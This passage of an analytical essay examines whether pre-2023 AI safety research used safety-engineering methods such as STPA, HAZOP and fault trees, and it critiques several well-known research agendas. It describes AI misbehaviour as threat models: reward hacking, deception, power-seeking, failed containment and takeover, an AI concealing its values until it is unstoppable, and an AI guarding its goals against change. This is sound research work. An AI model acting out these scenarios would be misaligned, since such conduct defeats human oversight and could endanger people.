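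Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue on philosophical grounds for an even wider definition. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They distinguish the concept people think they use (the "manifest" concept) from the one that determines what they do (the "operative" concept). Many AI safety researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, and the definition in *Concrete Problems* is close to it. But these researchers often treat work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal, so their operative concept is narrower. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the wide concept is the best one to have because it shows what the various kinds of work have in common, and because it would lead people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

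*What Is AI Safety?* also rejects the idea that AI safety is by definition a branch of safety engineering, a view it attributes to a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues. It objects that this "Engineering Conception" would exclude some projects that aim to reduce harm. Under its own broader definition, a philosopher's essay on surveillance is as much a part of AI safety as a safety engineer's fault tree.

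This is a good argument about what "AI safety" should mean from now on, but whether a group used certain methods before 2023 does not depend on which definition would have been best for it. If anything, the evidence Harding and Kirk-Giannini collected about the operative concept supports the narrower reading for those years.

### How far apart the groups were

Which groups to count as AI safety would matter less if they had routinely worked together. The largest study of whether they did is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, published in 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant.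 This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Roytburg and Miller classed authors as pure safety if their papers matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if they matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the two groups counts against each of them but only once in the total. The three figures agree to one decimal place if the calculation covers only authors who wrote about just one of the subjects. That would leave out the 2,328 mixed authors, who made up 51 per cent of the network. The result would then be good evidence that people who wrote only about one subject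 seldom worked with people who wrote only about the other, but little evidence about how the mixed authors collaborated.

The study's other headline number needs more caution. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. The abstract attributes more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two groups to 5 per cent of papers, but the results concern authors. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels over the same network, the top 5 per cent still lay on 86.4 per cent of the paths. So nearly all of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have a great many co-authors, and very little comes from a divide between safety and ethics. Better evidence of a divide is that 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs were connected within five steps of co-authorship,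 compared with 21.5 per cent under shuffled labels.

So the separation was real, though milder than the abstract suggests. About a third of the papers date from 2020 to 2022. But the study measures the wrong divide for testing P2. Its "safety" category combines alignment with robustness, and none of the 12 conferences specialises in safety engineering, so the assurance community hardly appears. The study shows some distance between alignment researchers and the people who audited algorithms for bias, but it doesn't measure how far either group was from people who knew how to do a hazard analysis.

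### What the assurance community had done by 2022

That last group had produced a lot of work. The survey by Qi and colleagues covers STPA, in which analysts look for unsafe control actions and work out how each could come about. A control action can be unsafe in four ways. An automatic emergency brake, for example, might fail to brake for a pedestrian, brake hard for a shadow while a lorry is close behind, brake too late, or release too soon.

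The survey started from 144 papers that mentioned STPA, or the accident model behind it, together with learning systems, robotics or machine learning. Removing duplicates and papers that mentioned the method only in passing left 31, dated from 2015 to 2023. Of these, 28 are from before 2023, including 15 from 2021 and 2022. Self-driving cars were the most common subject, followed by robots and ships, and other subjects included drones, a smart television and an e-health system. The survey covers only one method, so the total number of hazard analyses must have been higher.

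None of the named systems is a language model. The closest entry, from 2023, used ChatGPT to help analyse a car. Only two of the 31 papers examined how developers had built the system as well as how it operated. Qi and colleagues consider this a serious gap, since a machine-learning failure may originate in the training data or the training process, and analysing the finished car will not reveal that. The gap would also have made these papers less useful to a company such as OpenAI, whose products get most of their behaviour from training.

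All 31 papers produced safety requirements. The survey does not record whether a manufacturer acted on them, or which systems were products rather than prototypes or examples. The papers therefore belong at levels 3 and 4, in unknown proportions, and the survey provides no evidence for placing any of them at level 5.

Another group tried to close the gap by adapting an older method. HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. A team of experts goes through a plant piece by piece and combines a "guide word", such as "no", "more" or "late", with something the piece is supposed to do. For example, they combine "no" with "flow" and ask what happens if a pipe delivers nothing. Qi, Conmy and colleagues, from the University of Liverpool and the safety assurance firm Adelard, extended this method to machine learning in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis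 for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022).

They carried out a HAZOP on each of three levels of a system: the whole machine, the process of developing its model, and the layers inside the model. Their example was an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. At the level of the whole machine, combining "no" with "action" gave the hazard of an erratic path, because a vehicle that does nothing drifts with the current. One cause was a loss of camera data, and one remedy was a second guidance system that used sound. At the level of development, the guide word "less", which in a chemical plant might mean too little water, meant too little data. They found that people might label the training images wrongly, which would make the model inaccurate. They called this a "latent hazard" because a wrong label does harm only indirectly, by misleading a vehicle that may then hit something.

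This comes close to a hazard analysis of the training process, and the authors completed it before the first frontier safety framework. It also shows how much adaptation was necessary. The paper covers only the vehicle's perception system and leaves out its learned motion planning, so it belongs at the top of level 3. The fuller analysis they published with the project could reasonably be rated level 4.

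### Where the groups met

Several workshops brought this work to alignment researchers. The First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE) took place in Sweden in September 2018, alongside SAFECOMP. In April, Faria (2018, *WAISE 2018*) had forwarded the call for papers to the mailing list where Ladkin later voiced his doubts. Stuart Russell sat on the steering committee with Yampolskiy, Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars. Alongside safety standards and certification, the suggested topics included reward hacking (when a system finds an unintended way to score well) and scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems on tasks too long or too hard to check in full), both of which come from *Concrete Problems*.

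Two more series began in 2019, SafeAI at the AAAI conference and AISafety at the IJCAI conference. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) co-organised the first SafeAI, which had 22 papers according to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019). The bibliographic database dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* (2019) lists an invited talk on why an AGI should not have a utility function, a session on AGI safety, and a paper by Koopman and Frank Fratrik on the range of conditions that a self-driving car must handle. AISafety met in Macao in August. According to dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019), John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli of York gave an invited talk on the safety assurance of autonomous systems, and Victoria Krakovna, Shane Legg and others from DeepMind presented work on preventing side effects and on modelling AGI safety frameworks.

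These meetings are limited evidence. The programmes list the speakers but don't record who listened to them, and both workshops put self-driving cars in a separate session from alignment. No title in either programme mentions hazard analysis, FMEA, fault trees, STPA or safety cases, although titles are only a rough guide to contents. The workshops do show that by 2018 some senior alignment researchers were on committees with people who could have taught them the methods. This strengthens P3, at least on the question of ignorance.

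The organisers also tried to draw a common map of the field. *AI Safety Landscape* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020) presented AI safety as a domain that was stretching the limits of traditional safety engineering. The group included Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, and McDermid. At a meeting in February 2020, participants discussed whether AGI belonged on the map at all, although others in the field used "AI safety" to mean mainly the risk from AGI. The argument for including it was that many AGI problems have counterparts in present-day systems. The argument against was that AGI was still hypothetical, and that some of its problems might have little relevance to engineers and regulators in the near term.

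### Whom to count

P2 in its absolute form is false under the Safety Conception, because many of the 28 early STPA papers aimed to reduce harm from systems that learn. But this refutation is too easy, because people who complain that AI safety took safety engineering's words and left its methods don't mean that engineers of self-driving cars had never heard of hazard analysis.

The opposite mistake is to count only people who theorised about superintelligence. They had no real system to examine, so they could not reach levels 4 and 5, and P2 comes out true before anyone has looked at the evidence. Reclassifying people once they have used a method is a subtler form of the same mistake. For example, someone could say that Khlaaf's analysis of Codex belongs to another discipline because she is a safety engineer. If that is allowed, no counterexample can succeed. Membership has to depend on something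 other than the methods people used, such as who employed or funded them, where they published, and what they called their work at the time.

The claim is about a change in September 2023, so the comparison should cover the same people before and after that date. The people who changed were those at the companies developing the most advanced models and the alignment researchers who worked for or advised them. The engineers who analysed cars and ships were not part of this change, because they had started earlier. The fairest population for P2 is therefore the alignment community plus the companies' own research, policy and product-safety staff, whatever their training. Work by outside assurance and accountability researchers is evidence for P3, and counts against P2 only where those companies adopted it or took part in it.

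Awkwardly, this choice includes researchers at Google who designed internal audits, though many of them would have refused the label "AI safety", and excludes the Liverpool team, who used the label freely. It also makes a single hazard analysis of an OpenAI product stronger evidence against P2 than all 28 STPA papers.

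## System safety in machine-learning safety research agendas

A research agenda is a paper that sets out problems for other people to work on. Researchers in the alignment community and at AI companies published several between 2016 and 2022. An agenda would have been a natural place to call for hazard analysis of AI systems, and researchers didn't need a finished system to call for it.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

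Six researchers, four of whom worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, wrote the earliest of these agendas, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). They defined an accident as a case where the designers had a task in mind but the system they built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". They sorted accidents by whether the designers wrote down the wrong objective, the designers could not check the right one often enough, or the system learned badly. This gave five problems, which they illustrated with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

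| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision, so that it finds no mess and earns its reward |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone, because asking people about every object would take too long |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket |
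| Distributional shift | Use harsh chemicals in an office because they worked on factory floors |

The word "unexpected" makes this definition narrower than the one in system safety, where an accident is a loss whether or not anyone expected it. If a company knows that its test cars sometimes fail to detect pedestrians and still drives the cars on public roads, a pedestrian's death is an accident in the system safety sense but less clearly one under this definition.

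Amodei and colleagues considered treating side effects as specific to each task and leaving each designer to deal with them, which is roughly how a hazard analyst would proceed. They preferred to look for a general solution, because side effects such as knocking over furniture are bad in almost any job. One option was to penalise a robot for the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the room, $s_i$, and its initial state, $s_0$. But a robot trained this way would resist every change, including the ones people make. A better baseline is the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can itself be dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

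Engineers face the same difficulty when they choose a fail-safe state, but they resolve it separately for each machine. Amodei and colleagues arrived at it mathematically and left the general case as an open problem.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also has a short passage on engineers, whom it calls the "cyber-physical systems community". It praises their formal verification of the US aircraft collision avoidance system, meaning a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification, and adds that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. That is a fair reason not to copy the proofs, but it doesn't justify the passage's omission of hazard analysis, which doesn't depend on them.

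A 2018 post by DeepMind's safety team divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. The team used "assurance" to mean tools for monitoring and controlling a system in operation, such as ways to inspect its reasoning or interrupt it. In safety engineering, assurance means justified confidence that a system is safe enough, and a working off-switch would be only one piece of evidence in an assurance case. The post used the same term and some of the same design principles as safety engineering, but not its practice of building assurance cases.

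### *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues drew on safety engineering in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They wrote that "we should not procrastinate on safety engineering" and cited a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense to support Leveson's point about early design decisions. They also discussed "high reliability organisations", such as those that run aircraft carriers and nuclear plants, and recommended anomaly detectors that would warn operators without so many false alarms that the operators stopped paying attention.

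They also explained why the field could not rely on the old methods alone. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, whereas a machine-learning model runs on learned weights that people cannot read. It has no separate modules, so it is hard to find where an error came from. They argued that methods for electromechanical hardware, for which they cite a textbook on FMEA, had failed to carry over to software, and that methods for software would probably fail to carry over to machine learning. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats this conclusion and cites them for it.

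But engineers responded to the failure of the hardware methods by developing STPA, so the precedent is a better argument for adapting hazard analysis than for leaving it out.

The agenda had four areas: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (steering the system) and systemic safety (reducing hazards in the surroundings, such as cyberattacks). Hendrycks and colleagues drew these as a "Swiss cheese" model, taken from accident research, in which each layer of defence has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. They also called the four areas "interconnected and interdependent", noting, for example, that anomaly detection also helps to catch systems that game their objectives. A faulty detector could therefore weaken two layers at once, and such shared failures are the usual worry about defence in depth. They called the model "highly simplified"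 and did not develop it further.

An appendix contains a "hazard management framework", a table with 12 research problems as rows and five abstract hazards as columns, including "unknown unknowns" and "long tails" (rare, extreme events). A tick means that progress on the problem would reduce vulnerability or exposure to the hazard. A researcher could use the table to choose a topic. Although it resembles a hazard table, it would not show an engineer what might go wrong with a particular model.

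### *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*

The last of the four agendas, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), borrowed the most from safety engineering. It was a guide to analysing existential risk from AI that began with concepts from hazard analysis and system safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought the guide was necessary because the existing literature lacked a grounded discussion of risk and tended to rely on "a form of inchoate hazard analysis".

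This remark is some evidence for P2, since it comes from people inside the community who had read Leveson. But it is a single sentence with no survey behind it, and the researchers had a reason to describe a gap because they were introducing a guide to fill it. "Inchoate" means begun but undeveloped, so the remark is less critical of the field than P2 is. *Concrete Problems* fits that description quite well. It named ways for systems to go wrong, sorted them by cause and suggested remedies, but gave no procedure for deciding whether the list was complete for any given product.

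The guide's first tool is a risk equation:

$$\text{Risk}=\text{Hazard}\times\text{Exposure}\times\text{Vulnerability}$$

"Hazard" here covers how severe and how common the danger is. A chemical company can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building the plant far from a town, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. According to Hendrycks and Mazeika, alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, robustness reduces vulnerability, and systemic safety can reduce all three.

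They said that the equation is notional and that "×" only indicates interaction. It is useful for prompting three questions about each danger, but it does not work as a calculation. In an extended version, they divided the right-hand side by "ability to cope" and argued that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system, making the risk infinite. But if every existential risk is infinite, the equation cannot rank them, and ranking is a large part of what engineers want from a risk score.

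The second tool measures reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability $p$, its number of nines is

$$k=-\log_{10}(1-p).$$

A filter that blocks 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests has $1-p=0.001$ and $k=3$, or three nines of reliability. It lets through 100 of every 100,000 dangerous requests, while a filter with four nines lets through 10. At 99.5 per cent, $k$ is about 2.3. Most products can become reliable enough, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that existential risk has no such point, because there would be no recovery from the first failure. If catastrophes arrive at random at a constant rate, each extra nine makes civilisation last ten times longer on average. Cutting the risk from 1 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent would therefore raise the expected time until a catastrophe from about 100 years to about 1,000.

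That is a good argument for continuing to improve, but the measure is an odd choice for a guide that relies on Leveson. Her first lesson, as Dobbe quotes it, is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". The filter could have six nines of reliability and still be dangerous if its developers had left a whole class of requests off its block list. Also, nobody can measure $p$ for existential catastrophe.

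Hendrycks and Mazeika took two things more directly from Leveson. One was a diagram of a control structure, which shows how people and organisations keep a hazardous operation within safe limits. In STPA, analysts draw such a diagram for a specific system and then examine each arrow in turn. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a generic version to illustrate that monitoring and safety culture matter.

The other was her rejection of root causes. Older methods trace an accident back to the first event in a chain. In complex systems, causes combine and run in loops, so it is more useful to examine the many factors that contributed. Engineers use this idea to find more ways in which an accident could happen. Hendrycks and Mazeika also used it to argue that it was "simplistic" to require every research project to show that it reduces risk directly, since a project might improve safety culture or make safeguards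 cheaper. This is true, but it makes a claim of usefulness very hard to refute, whereas an engineer who invokes indirect causes still has to name the loss they lead to.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's appendices contain the nearest thing to a hazard analysis. They list eight speculative hazards, including deception, power-seeking and the use of AI in weapons, explain why each might arise, and match each to research that could reduce it. Deception, for example, might arise because winning approval by deceit may be easier than earning it, and the remedies include research on honest AI and on hidden functions in models. The appendices thus cover hazards, causes and controls, but they analyze "advanced AI" in general rather than a specific system, and researchers had yet to invent most of the controls.

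### The X-Risk Sheets

The guide ends with the X-Risk Sheet, a form of 15 questions that researchers could attach to a paper. The first half covers how the work reduces existential risk, directly or indirectly, and what future disaster it might prevent. It then has boxes to tick for weaknesses, such as results that rest on strong assumptions or a method that competitive pressure would push companies to abandon. The second half covers whether the work improves safety more than AI's general capabilities. Under the heading "Red Teaming", researchers describe a way the work could bring existential risk closer.

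Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five papers, and some of the answers were unflattering. They ticked the competitive-pressure box for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool, because the method reduces accuracy and takes extra computing time, and most practical classifiers do without it. In the sheet for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally, they admitted that the project had made a widely used software library faster, which helps capabilities research, but they judged the effect too minor to tick the corresponding box.

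The form therefore produces a written record and allows for unfavorable answers. Its results are less repeatable, because most of the substance is in free-form answers about the distant future, which two researchers could write very differently. An unfavorable answer also has no consequences. According to the instructions, individual responses do not settle whether a paper is relevant to reducing existential risk, and in these examples the form was filled in after the paper was written, too late to change the work.

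It is unclear how many researchers went on to fill in sheets for their own papers. The number has limited bearing on P2, because the sheets assess a paper's contribution to safety and do not list the hazards of any particular AI system.

### What STPA would find in the office robot

STPA, by contrast, starts from a system. Rismani and colleagues describe its four steps, and the robot from *Concrete Problems* is a convenient example to apply them to.

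1. **Purpose.** The analyst names the losses to avoid, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system. One loss is an injury to somebody in the office, and one hazard is water near live electrics while people are about. She draws the boundary around what the people involved can control: the robot, the office manager who gives it instructions, and the manufacturer that updates its software.
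2. **Control diagram.** She draws who or what controls what. The manufacturer changes the robot's software, the manager sets its schedule and marks no-go areas on its map, and the robot moves the mop. Control actions run down the diagram and feedback runs up. Each controller works from a model of the thing it controls, and the model may be wrong.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** She goes through the actions and asks when each would be dangerous. The robot might mop beside an open floor socket. The manager might not mark the socket as a no-go area, or might mark it too late.
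4. **Loss scenarios.** She works out how each unsafe action could come about. Perhaps a software update erased the map and nothing alerted the manager, who still believes that the robot will avoid the socket. This gives a safety requirement: after an update, the robot must not use water until the manager has confirmed the map.

*Concrete Problems* also describes a robot putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, but there the robot is experimenting while it learns. In this version, the robot has learned nothing wrong, and examining its training would not reveal the danger. However, an analyst who had never heard of reward hacking could easily miss the possibility that the robot might disable its own vision.

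### The criticism from system safety

The complaint that the agendas covered only the machine itself predates the X-Risk Sheets. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) tested three of the five problems against real cases. The paper is dated 2024, but Dobbe was already citing it in January 2022 as a 2020 paper.

They chose two fatal car crashes as examples for safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check afterwards what operators had been doing, but rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such crashes in the US, blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing its path. The driver could override the car, which alignment researchers call "safe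 interruptibility", but he had come to rely on the automation and did not react. The board found that Tesla's design had allowed this reliance.

Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight was a cancer-treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the tool drew on guidelines and journal articles instead. Then regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project closed without any doctor trusting the tool enough to use it on a patient. Raji and Dobbe concluded that machine learning suits only some tasks. IBM's most successful Watson product in healthcare worked on genetic data, which is plentiful and consistently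 recorded.

Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect was a lawsuit over Netflix's exposure of customers' records in a contest to improve its recommendations. Because the company benefited while its customers were harmed, Raji and Dobbe saw a conflict of interest, whereas in the agenda's terms it would be an oversight by a well-meaning designer.

Raji and Dobbe picked these few cases for their fit, and the fit is sometimes loose. Neither car was exploring in the agenda's sense of trying out actions to see what would happen, so the crashes don't count against safe exploration as a research problem. They do support the narrower point that a safeguard can work as designed while the people around it fail to use it, a failure that none of the five problems would lead a researcher to look for.

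In his own chapter, Dobbe goes further, arguing that training combines many dangerous situations into one number for the system to minimise, without anyone listing them. This can make them less likely but cannot rule them out. He recommended describing the whole controlled process instead and checking four conditions: that the controller has a goal that includes safety constraints, can affect the process, can observe it, and has an adequate model of it. His example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of an automated risk classification. The system acted on illegitimate inputs, and neither its model nor its goals accounted for the effect of an accusation on a family.

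Dobbe believes that analysts would "naturally" have identified these hazards if they had included the human side in the model. That may be too hopeful, because they would first have had to decide that the families belonged in the model, and officials who saw the families chiefly as suspects might have left them out. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in STPA, since an analyst's choices and values affect what it finds.

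### Is it fair to expect this of an agenda?

The best defence of the agendas is that they were not written to certify a system. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems "ready for experimentation today". They accepted that ad hoc fixes and case-by-case rules could handle many current problems, but hoped for principles that would still hold as systems became more autonomous. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for machine-learning researchers and chose problems those researchers could work on. This is a sensible division of labour, in which researchers discover that systems can game their rewards and a hazard analyst then adds reward gaming to the list of things to check.

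This reply explains why the agendas are not themselves hazard analyses, but not why they didn't ask for any. If existing methods do not fit machine learning, adapting them is a fairly concrete research problem. *Unsolved Problems* does not include it among its 12 problems, although it does suggest that tools for auditing might later belong under systemic safety. The Liverpool and Adelard researchers who adapted HAZOP in 2022 showed that such work was possible at the time. The reply is also a weak defence of *X-Risk Analysis*, which Hendrycks and Mazeika presented as a guide to analysing risk.

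### Later attempts to use STPA

The work of Rismani and colleagues gives some idea of what such research would have found. They analysed a text-to-image model as well as the sepsis alarm and the insulin controller. The text-to-image model is closer to large AI companies' products than the vehicles and robots in the Liverpool survey are. They drew three control diagrams for each of the three systems.

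Some of the difficulties were new. In a conventional plant it is usually clear what controls what, but the sepsis alarm's place in the diagram depends on the hospital. It is a tool if doctors may ignore it, but in effect it controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. Retraining may also change a model's abilities, so that safeguards designed for the old version no longer suit the new one. A text-to-image model has so many possible uses that "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary to analyse, so Rismani and colleagues narrowed it to making a storyboard for a video, where an artist controls the prompts and decides what to publish.

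Other findings had little to do with machine learning in particular. The people who built the image model often used data that another group had collected, with no way to report problems to that group. A doctor who misunderstood the sepsis alarm could order the wrong test even if the alarm's accuracy was acceptable, and checking the model alone would not reveal this risk.

The analyses took considerable effort, including eight months of monthly meetings with researchers for the insulin study, and eight interviews and a 15-person workshop for the image study. The lead author carried out the analyses and the co-authors reviewed them, so it remains uncertain whether an independent team would find the same hazards. None of the three systems was "agentic", in the sense of pursuing open-ended tasks, and Rismani and colleagues expect, but have not shown, that the method would help with such systems.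 Still, they mostly had to adapt how they interpreted each step, not the steps themselves.

On the scale of five levels of borrowing, DeepMind's use of "assurance" is at level 1, and *Concrete Problems* and *Unsolved Problems* are at level 2, as is Varshney's mapping. *X-Risk Analysis* reaches level 3, because Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed and illustrated a form of analysis, but did not apply it to a system that anyone was building or using.

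## A fault tree for catastrophe from superintelligence

Six years before Hendrycks and Mazeika complained of "inchoate hazard analysis", Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum tried to analyse the risk from advanced AI with a fault tree, a diagram used in safety engineering. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), they drew the tree for a scenario that had received a great deal of attention, in which an AI improves itself, becomes far more intelligent than people and takes control of the world. Barrett and Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and had already published a study of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

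### How a fault tree works

An analyst starts with one unwanted event, the "top event", and works downwards, asking at each step what would cause it. She joins the conditions with an AND gate if all of them have to hold, or with an OR gate if any one would be enough.

In the office robot example, the top event is somebody getting a shock from a wet socket. This requires that water reaches a live socket AND that the circuit breaker fails. Water reaches the socket if the manager never marked it as a no-go area OR if a software update erased the map. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. The two in this tree are an unmarked socket with a faulty breaker and an erased map with a faulty breaker. Because the breaker is in both, the analyst can see without any probabilities that testing it guards against both routes,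 while protecting the map guards against only one.

With probabilities, she can also calculate how likely the top event is:

$$P(A \text{ and } B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A), \qquad P(A \text{ or } B)=1-(1-P(A))(1-P(B)),$$

where the second formula assumes that $A$ and $B$ are independent. If the two map problems each have a probability of 0.1 and the breaker fails independently with probability 0.01, the risk of a shock is 0.19 × 0.01, or about 1 in 500. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 did this for nuclear power stations. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, it was the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

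### The six conditions

The top event in Barrett and Baum's fault tree is a "major global catastrophe" caused by a superintelligence. It sits above an AND gate, so two events must both occur. First, a "seed AI", which can repeatedly improve itself, takes off and gains a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough of a lead to dominate the world. Second, the resulting superintelligence acts unsafely. Each of these events requires three conditions, all of which must hold.

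| Second layer | Third layer | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gains decisive advantage | Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | It may be physically impossible or beyond human ability |
| | People build a seed AI | A review board might stop the project |
| | Containment fails | Developers might limit the takeoff or confine the AI |
| The AI acts unsafely | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Research on safe goals might succeed |
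| | The AI does not make its own goals safe | Very intelligent minds might turn out to be cooperative |
| | Nothing deters the AI | Another agent might persuade it that an attack is against its interests |

Because all the gates are ANDs, these three layers have a single minimal cut set, which contains all six conditions. Preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe, but safeguards can target at most five, because the first condition is a fact about the world that nobody can change.

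A calculation with invented numbers shows how the top of the tree behaves. Suppose each condition has a probability of 0.8, given that the ones before it hold. The probability of catastrophe is then

$$0.8^6\approx 0.26.$$

Halving any one of the six probabilities, from 0.8 to 0.4, halves the result to 0.13. So someone who thinks each step is likely should still think the whole sequence is fairly unlikely.

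Each 0.8 is the probability of a condition given that the ones before it hold. If it were instead the probability of each condition considered alone, the probability of all six together could be anything from 0 to 0.8. It would be near 0.8 if the same circumstances tended to produce all six, for example if a company in too much of a hurry to contain its AI also neglected the AI's goals. The result also depends on the number of steps. An analyst who divided the same story into ten steps and gave each a probability of 0.8 would get 0.11.

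### Where the gates are uncertain

The tree also has OR gates further down. People could build a seed AI by designing something new OR by copying a human brain into software. Copying a brain requires scanning it AND translating the scan AND running the simulation.

One of the gates seems to be wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either the limits on takeoff or the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, which is an OR gate. They then restate this as the AI taking off and nothing containing it, which is an AND gate. If, for illustration, each safeguard fails independently with probability 0.5, the OR version gives 0.75 and the AND version 0.25. The restatement must be correct, because an AI that never takes off does not need containing. This is probably a slip of wording, but it would have been much harder to notice in an essay about "containment" than in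 a fault tree.

Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to use for the AI's goals, so they labelled it "AND/OR?". They listed four kinds of measure that developers might build in before takeoff: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI improves itself, openness to further training, and anything else. If any one kind would be enough, the developers fail only when all four fail, so the gate should be AND. If all four are necessary, a single failure is enough, so the gate should be OR.

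If, for illustration, each failure independently has a probability of 0.5, the AND gate gives 0.06 and the OR gate gives 0.94. Choosing between the gates changes the result more than any plausible refinement of the 0.5 would. Barrett and Baum concluded that the combination of measures needed for safe goals was a key uncertainty, which is more useful than a general warning that safe goals are difficult to achieve.

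### Adding decisions to the tree

A fault tree shows what could cause a catastrophe but not what people could do about it, so Barrett and Baum added influence diagrams. In these diagrams, a box represents a decision, and arrows lead from it to the events it could make more or less likely. They included five interventions: setting up boards to review risky research, encouraging safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and using other AIs for enforcement.

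Each arrow leads to an event at the bottom of the tree because an intervention may work better in one place than another. A review board might stop a large project to imitate parts of the brain, but would find it harder to stop an AI that emerged from existing networks such as the internet. People with enhanced abilities might keep up with a slow takeoff but not a fast one. Encouraging safety research has 30 arrows, one for each combination of three approaches to safe goals, five kinds of failure, and two periods (before and during takeoff).

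The five interventions affect only three of the six conditions: whether anyone builds a seed AI, whether containment fails, and whether human attempts at safe goals fail. Barrett and Baum described their selection as illustrative, so the lack of an intervention for deterrence does not mean that none is possible.

### The model's limits

Barrett and Baum acknowledged their model's limits. Every variable is either true or false. They estimated no probabilities, because many were highly uncertain and rigorous estimates would have needed much more research. They took the structure from published writing on superintelligence, called the part about goals exploratory, and suggested readers treat the model as version 1.0.

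They also declined to define "major global catastrophe", except to assume that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself one. This is a weakness because a fault tree starts from a single unwanted event. A full hazard analysis would also grade severity, as OpenAI's analysis of Codex later did. The tree has six catch-all boxes, such as "other seed AI" and "other failure", which make it formally complete but are too vague to design safeguards against.

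### Putting numbers in

In one sequel, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017), Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy tried to quantify a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They matched each of three disagreements between the two men to one of the six conditions. They then chose probabilities to represent each man's arguments, and weights for how convincing they themselves found those arguments.

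| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Probability (Bostrom / Goertzel) | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | An AI could hide its real values until it was too strong to stop | It would give itself away before it learned to deceive | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Human attempts at safe goals fail | Giving an AI human values is extremely hard | It is harder than teaching most concepts, but feasible | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.3 |
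| The AI does not make its own goals safe | It would protect the goals it already had | Superintelligent minds might converge on universal values | 0.95 / 0.5 | 0.9 |

They set the other three conditions to 1. Multiplying the numbers gives a probability of catastrophe of about 0.51 on Bostrom's arguments, 0.1 on Goertzel's, and 0.25 with the weights. (The resemblance to the invented 0.26 above is a coincidence.)

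These figures are very weak evidence about the actual risk. Bostrom and Goertzel did not supply them, so 0.51 is not Bostrom's forecast. Baum and colleagues said that they gave three conditions a probability of 1 without justification, and that the creation of a seed AI was by no means guaranteed. They made the other estimates "with little effort" and warned that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

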